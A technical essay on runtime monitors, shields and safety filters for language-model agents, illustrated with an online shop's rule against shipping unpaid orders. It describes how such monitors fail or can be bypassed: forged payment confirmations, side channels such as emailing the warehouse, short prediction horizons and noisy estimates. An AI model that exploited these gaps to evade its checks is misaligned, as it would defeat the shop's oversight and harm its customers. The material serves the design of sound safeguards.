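Under the published requirement, a substitute that makes an unpaid shipment *more* likely passes 40% of the time. Requiring the substitute's estimate to be at least 0.4 below the original's, a margin of about twice the standard error of the difference, prevents nearly all such mistakes. However, it also rejects a perfect substitute about two-thirds of the time, because no estimate can be 0.4 lower when the original's is below 0.4.

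The fixed level looks good in the table, partly because it ignores the original's noisy estimate. It does worse when the original is riskier. A substitute that cuts the true risk from 0.6 to 0.2 would meet the fixed level of 0.1 only 38% of the time. If the monitor keeps drawing new candidates until one passes, and useless candidates each have a 15% chance of passing, one will get through after about seven attempts on average.

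More continuations help with all of this. With 100 continuations for each option, a margin of 0.11 would accept about 5% of useless substitutes and more than three quarters of substitutes that halve the risk. But each comparison would then require 200 simulated orders.

### Picking the best of several candidates

In their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues have the agent generate five outputs and keep the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all five have a true risk of 0.3, the lowest of the five estimates will average about 0.14. The monitor would then appear to have halved the risk, when it had only picked the candidate whose sample happened to contain the fewest violations. This is why the best-scoring of five candidates that don't reduce the risk passes the published requirement 90% of the time.

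When the best option is chosen by a noisy test, its score tends to overstate how good it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied it in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the winning rewrite's real advantage over the average rewrite in its batch was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage.

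Picking the best-scoring candidate is still worthwhile if the candidates' true risks differ. Suppose those risks vary around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. By Hu and Tang's formula, the monitor would rate the best of five about 0.2 safer than the average candidate, but the shop would get a real improvement of only about 0.07.

The same bias affects the *original* output if the monitor acts only after an alarm. Suppose the alarm goes off when the predicted risk reaches 0.5. An output with a true risk of 0.3 will occasionally reach that level by chance, and its estimate will then average 0.54. If the monitor reuses this estimate for the comparison, a substitute that is no safer passes 96% of the time, and the predicted risk appears to fall from 0.54 to 0.30. The monitor can avoid both biases by drawing new continuations for the original and the chosen substitute after making its choice.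 Hu and Tang found that a similar check, on 64 questions not used in the selection, removed the average bias from the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points.

How large the margin should be depends on what the changes usually do, as well as on the noise. Under Hu and Tang's assumptions, the best threshold for the measured improvement is

$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2},$$

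where $\mu$ is the average true improvement from changes of this kind, $s$ is how much that improvement varies, and $e$ is the standard error of the measurement. Suppose earlier tests showed that reminders lower the risk by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With ten continuations per option, $e^2$ is about 0.042 and the threshold is $-0.42$. The monitor should then add the reminder unless it looks at least 0.42 *worse*, because the earlier tests are much better evidence than twenty simulated orders. If changes of this kind raised the risk by 0.1 on average, the threshold would be $+0.42$.

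In Hu and Tang's experiments, neither a calibrated threshold nor a second test on separate questions did better over whole runs than the simple rule of accepting any measured gain. That may not hold for monitors. Their systems reused the same questions in every round, so a version that had won by luck kept its inflated score and was harder to replace, which may have made the simple rule stricter than it looks. A monitor that draws new continuations at every step doesn't keep inflated scores, so the rule wouldn't be made stricter in this way.

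### The task, and the size of the change

Even with exact predictions, the inequality would cover only the risk of breaking the rule. A monitor that replaces every output with "Please wait" reduces the risk of an unpaid shipment to zero. It meets every requirement in the table that can be met given the original output, but it also stops the shop from selling kettles.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* contains an experiment close to this extreme. The researchers gave agents office-style digital tasks and had a world model check proposed actions before they ran. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, the checks raised the safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100 and slightly lowered the task completion score, from 83.6 to 82.4. When the researchers inverted the world model's predictions, the safety score rose further, to 90.1, but the task completion score fell to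 13.7. The inverted predictions did better on safety alone, probably because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule.

The shop could write part of the task as a rule, such as its promise to ship within two days of payment. If the pattern also covered that promise, "Please wait" would stop being a safe answer once the customer had paid. But the monitor would need one number for both rules, and the probability of breaking either one treats shipping an unpaid kettle and shipping a paid one late as equally bad. Much of what a good shop does, like answering a question about descaling, is hard to write as a rule.

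*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) measures a monitor's harm to the task as "utility loss", the probability that it alters an action, given that the action complied with the rules. A monitor is "transparent" if it never alters a run in which every action the agent proposes is compliant. A monitor that detects a "pending" record and blocks only the shipping command can meet this standard. A monitor that acts on forecasts generally can't, because it intervenes at step 2, when the agent hasn't broken a rule and might never break one. For such a monitor, the requirement can't forbid unnecessary changes, so it has to limit the harm from them.

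Ray's measure weights every alteration equally, so adding "please" to a message counts as much as cancelling an order. The inequality also ignores the size of a change. Under it, a one-line reminder and a complete rewrite of the customer's message are equally acceptable if they produce the same prediction, though the shop would prefer the reminder.

### Short sight

A change can also pass because it delays the danger until after the period the monitor's prediction covers. Suppose the customer is pressing for the kettle and the agent has two possible replies.

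| Reply | Risk at the next step | Risk after that, if nothing has gone wrong yet |
|---|---|---|
| A: "It will go out today" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B: "It can't go out until your payment is confirmed" | 0.2 | 0 |

Reply A calms the customer, but by the evening the agent has a promise to keep and may ship without a confirmation. Reply B starts an argument immediately, and the agent may give in. If it doesn't, the customer accepts the delay and the risk of a violation passes.

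With a horizon of one step, the monitor prefers A, because 0.1 is lower than 0.2. The total risks are

$$\text{A: } 1 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55, \qquad \text{B: } 0.2.$$

If the agent proposes B, both the published requirement and the strict version allow the monitor to replace it with A, which nearly triples the risk. Using more continuations wouldn't help, because the one-step estimates in this example are already exact.

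The monitor wouldn't detect the mistake later, because at the next step it again compares two continuations of the current history, which now includes the promise. Every available reply may carry a risk of about 0.5, so whatever the monitor does looks no worse than the alternative. A monitor can therefore satisfy the inequality at every step and still leave the order worse off than if it had never intervened.

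In one experiment, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tested nearly exact one-step predictions by running each proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and checking the result before allowing the action. Agents still broke rules later in the run, and the safety score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 achieved with the world model's ordinary predictions.

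Predicting two steps ahead would be enough in the example, but a different order could go wrong at step three. The shop's payment rule can only be broken while the order is open, so the prediction could run until the order closes. A Markov chain like ProbGuard's can calculate that risk without a fixed number of steps. For rules that never expire, only a guarantee over all future steps would be enough.

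Predictions also tend to get worse as the horizon grows. In the same study, several models caught far fewer of the risky cases beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy held up. Most steps are harmless, so a model can miss the few risky ones and still be accurate overall. *DreamGuard* separately scores the immediate hazard of an action and the risk that has built up over the run, then combines evidence from several horizons before it decides. That should help with reply A, provided the model has learned that such promises tend to lead to bad outcomes.

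### Which history does the rule judge?

In the inequality, the history includes the *rewritten* input, and the property is evaluated on that history. This creates a loophole in the shop example. The monitor could replace "I've paid, please hurry" with "Payment confirmed by provider". A labeller that reads this would mark the order as paid, so the verdict would become "satisfied" and the predicted safety would rise to 1. The agent would then ship a kettle that nobody has paid for. The definition allows this because $i'$ can be any possible input.

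A monitor can hide a violation by accident, even though no sensible developer would build one to forge confirmations. Suppose another rule says that if a customer claims to have paid, the agent must check with the provider within two steps. A monitor that deletes "I've paid" because the phrase tends to mislead the agent also deletes the event that triggers the rule. The record then contains no violation, even though the customer made the claim and nobody checked it.

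Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm differs from their definition here. When it intervenes, it overwrites the agent's output with the substitute, but the labeller still reads the original input. This is the better choice for the shop, because the customer did write "I've paid" and the substitute is the output that takes effect. Ray likewise judges safety on the actions that take effect, not on those the agent proposed.

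A monitor that changes inputs or outputs has to keep two histories. One is the rewritten history, including any reminders, which the monitor needs to predict what the agent will do because the agent reacts to what it reads. The other records what customers and tools actually sent and which outputs actually took effect, which the monitor needs to decide whether the predicted behavior breaks the rule. With both, a monitor that forges a confirmation will correctly predict that the agent will ship and break the rule, because no real confirmation was sent.

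### A more useful requirement

Let $R(i, o)$ be the probability that the order breaks a rule between now and the moment it closes, judged on the record of what was really sent and done. Let $T(i, o)$ be the expected value of the order to the shop and the customer apart from the rule, for instance the chance that a paid kettle arrives on time. The monitor may replace $(i, o)$ with $(i', o')$ only if

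$$\underline{R(i, o) - R(i', o')} \;\geq\; \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \overline{T(i, o) - T(i', o')} \;\leq\; c.$$

The line below the first difference marks the lower end of a confidence interval, and the line above the second marks the upper end. The monitor calculates both ends from continuations it samples after choosing the substitute and from any earlier tests of the same kind of change. The shop chooses $\delta$, the smallest reduction in risk worth having, and $c$, the largest acceptable loss in task performance. If several changes pass, the monitor makes the smallest one. If none passes, it leaves the input and output alone and alerts a clerk.

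This requirement still concerns predictions, so the shop can find out whether the monitor works only by comparing actual outcomes with and without it. The amount of sampling needed to meet the requirement differs between the two steps in the kettle order. At step 3, the shipping command is certain to break the rule, so $R(i, o)$ is 1 and needs no sampling. If two of ten continuations after the substitute end badly, the 95% upper limit for its risk is about 0.51, so the reduction is at least 0.49. Ten continuations are therefore enough to justify stepping in, as long as the delay costs less than $c$. At step 2, the risk is only 0.3, and ten continuations per option would usually be too few to justify even a perfect reminder. The monitor would need many more, or good evidence from past orders that such reminders work.

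## When can a correction be guaranteed to keep a system safe?

A requirement based on sampled continuations is only as reliable as the samples. Computer security, hardware design and control engineering have older kinds of monitor that are proven to be able to keep a system within the rule whatever the system does, so the guarantee doesn't depend on forecasting its behavior.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

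*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and can stop it just before a step that would break a rule. It proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a rule is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation could repair.

The monitor observes only one run, so the rule must be one that a single run can keep or break on its own. A ban on leaking secrets doesn't meet this condition, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have produced if the secret had been different. The monitor also has no information about future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will correct it. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.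 Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

The shop's payment rule qualifies, but the rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice does not. Schneider gives an example from commerce that falls between the two. Once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service. But a seller who does nothing still complies, and no halting monitor can guarantee delivery.

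Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that nobody may have to wait for a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. A violation becomes final at a definite moment, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. The shop's promise to ship within two days of payment has the same problem, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor halts the agent. If the promise counted the agent's steps instead of days, the monitor could prevent a violation by halting the agent before the deadline, but that wouldn't help the customer. Basin et al. (2012) later refined Schneider's setting to overcome several of its limitations. For the shop, it is useful to distinguish events that a monitor can prevent, such as a shipping command, from events that it can only observe, such as midnight.

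Schneider's result also assumes that the program can't tamper with the monitor and that the monitor receives every relevant step. He warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that whoever writes the rule has to find them all. If the shop's agent can email the warehouse, it could get unpaid kettles shipped that way even if the monitor on the shipping command works perfectly.

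### Monitors that edit

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, gave monitors more power. Their edit automata can suppress a program's actions and insert new ones, as well as halt the program. They ask two things of any such monitor:

- Soundness: whatever comes out of the monitor obeys the rule.
- Transparency: if the program's own run obeys the rule, the monitor preserves its meaning.

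The strictest form of transparency, which is close to Ray's definition, requires a monitor to pass through any run that obeys the rule unchanged, one action at a time. The following comparison of several monitors for the payment rule assumes a perfect labeller and no second route to the warehouse.

| Monitor | Sound? | Transparent? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports unpaid shipments | No | Yes |
| Adds a reminder when the predicted risk is high | No, the agent may ship anyway | No, it also changes orders that would have gone well |
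| Replaces every output with "Please wait" | Yes | No |
| Blocks the shipping command until the provider confirms payment | Yes | Yes |

Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce exactly the safety properties, the same ones as a monitor that only halts, under the strict form of transparency and if the program can take any actions in any order. Suppose a run has broken a rule but a later step could still repair it. The monitor would have to change the run now in case the repair never comes. If the repair does come, the original run complied with the rule, and strict transparency required the monitor to leave it unchanged.

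If the monitor may delay actions, however, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a program can check on finite runs. The automaton holds back the monitored system's actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them together. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. If a customer pays first, the monitor holds the payment while the customer browses, then releases the payment and the apples together. If a customer takes apples and doesn't pay straight away, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction.

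The shop could hold a premature shipping command in the same way and release it when the confirmation arrives. It could not hold the query to the payment provider, because the agent needs the answer before it can continue. Ligatti and colleagues recognise this problem and say that the strict standard is often the right one for interactive programs. Agents built on language models are interactive in this sense, because they read the results of most tool calls before taking the next step. Even the held shipping command needs a reply. If the monitor returns "accepted", the agent may tell the customer that the kettle is on its way while the command is still being held.

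Inserting actions would help with the two-day promise. If the agent hasn't shipped a paid kettle by Wednesday afternoon, the monitor issues the shipping command itself, and if the agent issues the same command an hour later, the monitor suppresses the duplicate. This only works if the monitor receives the time as an input and has permission to ship. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to produce some actions, for instance because they require a password. In the shop's case, no monitor can make the payment for the customer.

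Soundness and transparency also don't determine what a monitor should do with a run that breaks the rule. The general method releases the longest initial part that follows the rule and withholds the rest. If the agent issued one command to ship an unpaid order, its later answer to a question about descaling would never reach the customer. A monitor that drops only the command is just as sound and transparent, and much more useful.

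### Shields

In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) add the requirement that the monitor, which they call a shield, change the system's output only when necessary, and then as little as possible. They designed it for hardware that has to produce an output at every moment, so their shields can't halt or delay anything.

One example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have a green light. Both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and for a moment whenever the green light passes from one road to the other. If the controller turns both lights green, the shield turns at least one of them red. Otherwise, it leaves the controller's output unchanged.

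The third rule makes the correction harder. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller outputs green for both roads. The shield could leave the farm road green or turn both lights red, but it cannot determine which output the controller should have produced. It therefore tracks both possibilities until later outputs show which one was correct. Bloem and colleagues also limit how long the shield may deviate from the controller's outputs after a violation. If a second violation occurs during this recovery, the shield no longer keeps its changes small and only enforces the rules.

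A shield is computed from the rules and not the controller's design, so a company can use one to protect a component even if the supplier keeps its source code secret. A company that uses a language model it can't inspect is in a similar position.

To find out which outputs are safe, Bloem and colleagues treat the problem as a game. In each round, the environment picks an input, the system picks an output, and together they determine the next state. The system wins if it never enters a state where a rule is broken. Let $W_0$ be the set of all states in which no rule is broken. The computer then repeatedly removes the states from which the environment could force the system out of the set:

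$$W_{n+1} = \{\, s \in W_n : \text{for every input } i \text{ some output } o \text{ leads from } s \text{ to a state in } W_n \,\}.$$

With finitely many states, this stops after finitely many rounds. From every state in the final set $W$, the shield can keep the system in $W$ whatever the input. It lets an output through if that output leads to a state in $W$, and otherwise substitutes one that does. If the system starts in $W$, it never breaks a rule.

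Suppose a customer pays for a kettle on Monday, the shop must ship it by Wednesday, and the warehouse needs one day's notice to pack it.

| Day | Not packed | Packed |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Any action is safe | – |
| Tuesday | The agent must order packing today | The agent can ship today or tomorrow |
| Wednesday | Removed, because nothing can ship in time | The agent must ship today |

The rewritten rule in the earlier example showed only that the order had to ship by Wednesday. The shield's calculation includes a model of the warehouse, so it also shows that packing must be ordered by Tuesday. If the model allows for the warehouse losing a packing day, that deadline moves to Monday.

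The calculation can also show that no shield exists. Suppose the shop promises to ship within two days of the *order*, whether or not the customer has paid. If a customer never pays, the shop must break either this promise or the payment rule. The calculation therefore removes from $W$ the state in which a new order arrives, so the shop can discover the conflict before it makes the promise.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose and correct the choice if it is unsafe. For a language-model agent, the first would mean removing the shipping tool from its menu until the payment arrives, and the second would mean blocking the call. Either way, the guarantee also covers the learning period, however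 badly the agent behaves.

Alshiekh and colleagues compare the shield's task to keeping a car from driving off a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, when a monitor that only checks for the fall would detect no problem. A shield doesn't need a complete model of the environment, and a rough one with few states can be enough. But the model must be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real environment might do. If it leaves out ice, for example, the safety guarantee doesn't cover icy roads.

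When the model must include every possible event, there may be no states left from which a violation is always avoidable. Probabilistic shields instead limit the chance of a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) tested them in the arcade game PAC-MAN and in a warehouse, looking ten steps ahead. A limit over so few steps is much weaker than a guarantee for the whole run, because small risks add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) continues this work for Markov decision processes, which model environments where an action's outcome is partly random.

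### Brakes, barriers and backup controllers

Control engineers usually deal with speeds and distances instead of lists of states. They call their monitors safety filters, and a car approaching stationary traffic shows how these filters work.

At speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$, the car needs $v/a$ seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is $v/2$, so it travels

$$\frac{v}{a} \times \frac{v}{2} = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

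If the distance left is $d$, the margin is

$$B = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

As long as $B$ is at least zero, the car can still stop in time. Once $B$ is negative, the car will hit the traffic whatever it does. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop, so the filter must brake at full force when 40 metres are left. A monitor that only predicted collisions within the next second would not brake until 20 metres were left, and the car would hit the traffic at about 51 km/h.

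The simplest filter lets the driver do anything while $B$ is positive and brakes fully when it reaches zero. A gentler one limits how fast the margin may shrink. If the driver's acceleration is $u$, the margin changes at the rate

$$\dot B = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{a}\right).$$

The filter requires $\dot B \geq -\alpha B$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. This is a barrier condition. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so a margin that starts above zero never falls below it. For the car, the condition becomes

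$$u \leq a\left(\frac{\alpha B}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has these limits:

| Distance left | Margin | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s², full braking |

The filter then makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition:

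$$u^* = \arg\min_u\, (u - u_{\text{proposed}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot B \geq -\alpha B.$$

If the driver wants to accelerate at 1 m/s², the filter allows it at 100 metres and reduces it to zero at 80. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so the filter always has a permitted action. The ride is smoother than with the simple version, but the filter intervenes earlier. The simple version does not intervene until 40 metres.

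The simple version is an example of the Simplex architecture, which has a capable controller that nobody has been able to verify, a simpler backup controller with a safety proof, and a switch between them. The switch allows the capable controller's action only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The proof is by induction. Suppose the backup can keep the system safe starting from the current state. If the switch allows the capable controller's action, the backup can also keep the system safe starting from the next state, because the switch checked this. If the switch blocks the action, the backup acts, and by assumption it can continue to keep the system safe. So if the system starts in a state that the backup can handle, it always stays in such states.

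Unlike the inequality in the previous section, this check takes into account what happens later. The inequality would allow gentle braking at 30 metres because it is better than no braking, whereas Simplex would have started braking at 40 metres.

The proof depends on the numbers being right. If rain reduces the maximum deceleration to 3 m/s², the car needs 67 metres to stop. If the filter starts braking at 40 metres, the car will still be moving at about 46 km/h when it reaches the traffic. If the road is dry but the sensor reads five metres too long, the car hits the traffic at about 25 km/h. And if the filter checks only twice a second while the car holds its speed, it has to start braking ten metres earlier. A designer would therefore assume the worst road, the largest sensor error and the longest delay, and accept that the car brakes earlier than it usually needs to.

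### What a language-model agent lacks

Different rules for the shop's agent meet the conditions of these proofs to different degrees.

| What the proof needs | Car | Payment rule | "Never mislead a customer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state the monitor can measure | Distance and speed | The provider's payment record | What the customer believes, which the monitor can't measure |
| A model of everything that might happen next | Limits on speed and braking | The record says "paid" or it doesn't | How any customer might read any message |
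| A fallback that is always safe | Brake to a stop | Don't ship | None, since silence can also mislead |
| Control over every relevant action | The brakes and the accelerator | The shipping command, if it is the only route | Every message |

The monitor can guarantee the payment rule if it has a reliable connection to the payment records and sole control of the shipping command. It doesn't need a model of how the agent behaves, because the proof allows for any action the agent might propose. The guarantee would still hold if the agent were replaced by a new version, a customer tried to manipulate it, or it deliberately tried to ship early, as long as neither the agent nor the customer could tamper with the records or the monitor.

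The rule about misleading customers meets almost none of the conditions. Another language model could label messages as misleading or not, but the labellers in Alamdari and colleagues' experiments made mistakes even about simpler facts. If a label is wrong, a proof that relies on it can't guarantee the customer's protection. The only conservative model anyone could write of how people respond to text is one in which any sentence might lead to anything, and under that model no reply would count as safe.

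Refusing to act is a safe fallback for the payment rule, but the agent breaks the two-day promise by not acting. An agent that stops halfway through moving orders from one database to another may leave some of them in neither. The shop would have to identify a safe way to stop for each task before relying on a filter.

A monitor can use forecasts of the agent's behaviour alongside a proven safeguard, but the forecasts can't replace the proof. For example, a monitor could use a forecast to decide when to remind the agent about a pending payment, while a separate check on the shipping command guarantees that no unpaid kettle leaves the shop. If the reminder fails, the check still blocks the shipment, and the shop loses only some time.

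### Safety filters for conversations

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose extending safety filters to rules that depend on how people react, which are the hardest to prove anything about. In their main example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The advice "take a bowl" is harmless by itself, but a few steps later the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that predicted far enough ahead would change the advice to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

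They treat the conversation as a game between the AI and an imaginary opponent, who chooses the worst thing the person might plausibly do. The state $z$ is the AI's internal representation of the situation, and a margin $\ell(z)$ measures how far that situation is from harm. It is negative once harm has occurred. The value of a starting state $z_0$ is the smallest margin that the AI can guarantee over the whole interaction:

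$$V(z_0) = \max_{\text{AI's behaviour}}\; \min_{\text{person's behaviour}}\; \min_{t \geq 0}\; \ell(z_t).$$

If $V$ is at least zero, the AI can prevent harm whatever the person does within the assumed limits. The braking car is a special case with no person's actions to account for. If $\ell$ is the distance to the traffic, the car does best by braking fully, which guarantees a minimum distance equal to the margin $B$.

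Like Simplex, the filter has a fallback designed only to avoid harm, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still succeed after a proposed action, and a rule for replacing the action if it would not. By Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem, the system never enters a state that the AI classifies as harmful if the fallback can keep the starting state safe, the monitor's checks are accurate, and the person stays within the assumed limits. As with shields, this guarantee holds whatever the supervised AI model does.

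However, the theorem covers only what the AI classifies as harmful. If the chatbot's representation leaves out what the bowl is made of, the filter can satisfy the theorem and the microwave can still catch fire. It is also difficult to decide what limits to assume on the person's behaviour. If the child might do anything with a bowl, no advice that mentions one is safe, but if the designers exclude strange behaviour, the guarantee doesn't cover a child who behaves strangely. Bajcsy and Fisac leave this choice to the designers, who could, for example, exclude people who knowingly do something harmful.

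Bajcsy and Fisac present their work as a roadmap and don't test a working filter. Their evidence that an AI could recognise harm is a few conversations in which GPT-4 discussed household hazards. Because the components would be learned and therefore approximate, they expect such filters to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

### A learned filter in a driving simulator

Bajcsy and Fisac later supervised a project that built such a filter, called ReGuard, and tested it on language models (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025, *From Refusal to Recovery*). The team trained a small language model by trial and error in simulators to estimate how close each possible action would eventually bring the system to failure, assuming the best possible actions afterwards. The same model supplies the fallback, which is the action with the best estimate. ReGuard therefore learns an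 approximation of the value $V$, without a worst-case opponent or a proof.

In the main experiment, a car had to steer around obstacles and stay on the road. At each step, the guardrail received a written description of the scene and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. In the first test, each guardrail steered for the whole trip.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
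| Filter with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step training, with labels from that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, with a language model as judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard performed fairly close to the filter that had exact positions, so most of the information it needed was available in the text. Even the best filter failed on 13.2% of trips, perhaps because some started in positions where failure was unavoidable or because its training was imperfect. GPT-5's result is little evidence of what the strongest models can do now, especially with more time to reason.

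Pandya and colleagues then let other language models drive and had the guardrails take over only when their monitors predicted a failure. ReGuard produced the highest success rate with every driver. They also tested a monitor trained to predict only whether the *next* action would cause a crash, paired with the recovery policy that had failed on 16.2% of trips when it steered throughout. This combination barely improved the success rate, because the monitor handed over control when it was too late to recover. A good fallback helps little unless the monitor triggers it while it can still work, which the switch in a Simplex system has to check.

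A monitor without a fallback had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation let it stop the trip before a crash. A real car at speed would still be moving along the road after the monitor withheld an output.

ReGuard's own monitor falls well short of the theorem's conditions. It approved 99% of the actions after which its fallback could keep the car safe, but rejected only 56% of those after which the fallback failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates its fallback's ability to recover. In the braking example, the equivalent error would be overestimating how well the brakes work.

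Another experiment came closer to the original proposal by putting a simulated driver, played by a second language model, between the AI and the car. ReGuard gave advice when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% of trips, and ReGuard intervened at 62.1% of steps. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. In both cases, the researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action and it only had to phrase the advice, so the experiment mainly tests whether ReGuard can persuade the driver.

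ReGuard also depends on a simulator that reports the true outcome of each training run, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for AI agents don't have one. They built one for online shopping, where the guardrail had to remove items from a cart to stay within a $50 budget. It succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o without any special training. A budget is easy to simulate because the outcome is a sum, but to train a filter that stops messages from misleading customers, the shop would need simulated customers who misunderstand messages in the same ways as real ones.

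## How can a monitor change what a language model does, and do violations fall?

A developer without a simulator can't train a guardrail like ReGuard, and if another company provides the agent's model, the developer probably can't retrain the agent either. The developer can still ask the model for another answer, add something to the prompt, or use a different model's answer. Alamdari and colleagues tested these three methods on agents that sometimes broke rules they had been given.

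### Drawing the output again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Suppose that at step 3 of the kettle order, the agent would ship the kettle on seven attempts out of ten and ask the customer to wait on the other three. If the monitor draws five outputs, the chance that at least one is a request to wait is 83%. The monitor then estimates the risk after each output and keeps the one with the lowest estimate.

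Resampling can only find replies that the agent already gives some of the time. If 5% of the agent's replies ask the customer to wait, five draws will include such a reply only 23% of the time. A higher temperature makes the candidates more varied. Alamdari and colleagues drew them at 0.8, although their agents normally ran at 0.2.

Their inequality, which rules out changes that worsen the predicted outcome, always holds if the agent's original output is one of the candidates, because the lowest predicted risk in the set can't be higher than the original's. It may not hold if the monitor discards the original and draws five new outputs. In the example, all five would be shipping commands 17% of the time, and if the original was a request to wait, the monitor would then cause the violation. Alamdari and colleagues don't say whether their five candidates included the original.

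The monitor kept the candidate reply with the fewest predicted violations, which may not be the one most likely to avoid violations altogether. Suppose one reply is certain to break exactly one rule, and another has a 50% chance of breaking three rules and otherwise breaks none. The expected numbers of violations are 1 and 1.5, so the monitor would pick the reply that is certain to break a rule.

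### Adding the residual rule to the prompt

Constraint-guided prompting changes the input. When the monitor predicts a violation, it translates the residual rule into plain language and adds it to the prompt, and the model answers again. In the experiment, the added text began "VERY IMPORTANT: PAY ATTENTION" and asked the agent to double-check that its response complied.

How much the agent learns from a reminder depends on the rule. If a customer paid on Monday and the order hasn't shipped by Wednesday, the residual of the two-day promise is "ship today". That is more useful than the promise itself, because the monitor has already worked out the date. The residual of the payment rule stays the same until the customer pays or the agent ships, so a reminder only repeats what the agent has already read. The rules in the Trucks puzzle are all of this kind. In ScienceWorld, five of the eight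 rules can require or forbid something at the very next step, such as requiring an agent that opens a door to then go through it. Reminders should help more there.

A reminder takes one extra call to the model, but it isn't guaranteed to lower the risk, because the agent may ship anyway. A reminder about one rule can also make the agent more likely to break another. If the monitor writes "Today is the deadline, ship now" about a paid toaster, the agent may ship the unpaid kettle too. The monitor can check the inequality only after it has the new output.

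### Using another model's output

In model substitution, the monitor replaces the agent's output with one from a model that should follow the rules more reliably. A shop could run a cheap model for most steps and pay for a better one when the predicted risk is high. In the experiment, the substitute was the same model with a different prompt, which listed the agent's past actions and the rules but left out the task.

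A substitute model that doesn't know the task can follow the rules without doing anything useful. No rule in the Trucks experiment restricts driving, so the substitute could drive an empty truck back and forth forever. The agent normally resumes control at the next step, which limits the wasted steps. But if the agent proposes the same risky move again, the monitor may replace it again.

A compliant output can also raise the risk of a violation, because the original agent has to continue from where the substitute leaves it. In ScienceWorld, a substitute that opens a door breaks no rule, but the agent must then go through it and may have planned to do something else. A substitution therefore needs a check afterwards, as a reminder does.

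The table shows how many model calls one intervention takes when each estimate uses ten continuations of three steps. These are in addition to the 30 calls the monitor makes at every step to check for danger. Using a language model as the labeller would add more.

| Method | What changes | Extra calls without a check | Extra calls with a check | Does the inequality hold by construction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
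| Choosing from the original and four new outputs | The output | – | 154 | Yes, on the estimates |
| Adding the residual rule | The input, and through it the output | 1 | 61 | No |
| Substituting another model's output | The output | 1 | 61 | No |

Resampling has no version without a check, because the monitor needs the estimates to choose a candidate.

### The published algorithm

Alamdari and colleagues call their system TRAC, short for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. The version that predicts and intervenes repeats this loop at every step:

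1. Estimate the risk by sampling continuations, leaving the later inputs empty.
2. Get the agent's output.
3. If the predicted risk is at or above the threshold $\tau$, change the input where the method calls for it, get an output from the substitute model, and use that instead of the agent's. For reminders and resampling, the "substitute" is the agent's own model.
4. Label the history, including the output that takes effect, and rewrite the rule.
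5. Report the verdict. If it is final, restore the original rule and carry on.

As printed, the algorithm estimates the risk before the agent produces its output, so the estimate describes what the agent tends to do at this point, not what it is about to do. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three of ten continuations ship the unpaid kettle, so the monitor doesn't act. If the agent's real output is then the shipping command, the command takes effect and the monitor reports a violation it could have blocked. If instead seven of the ten continuations ship the kettle but the agent's real output is a polite request to wait, the monitor replaces a harmless reply.

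Checking the proposed output against the rule before it takes effect would prevent the missed shipment without any simulated futures.

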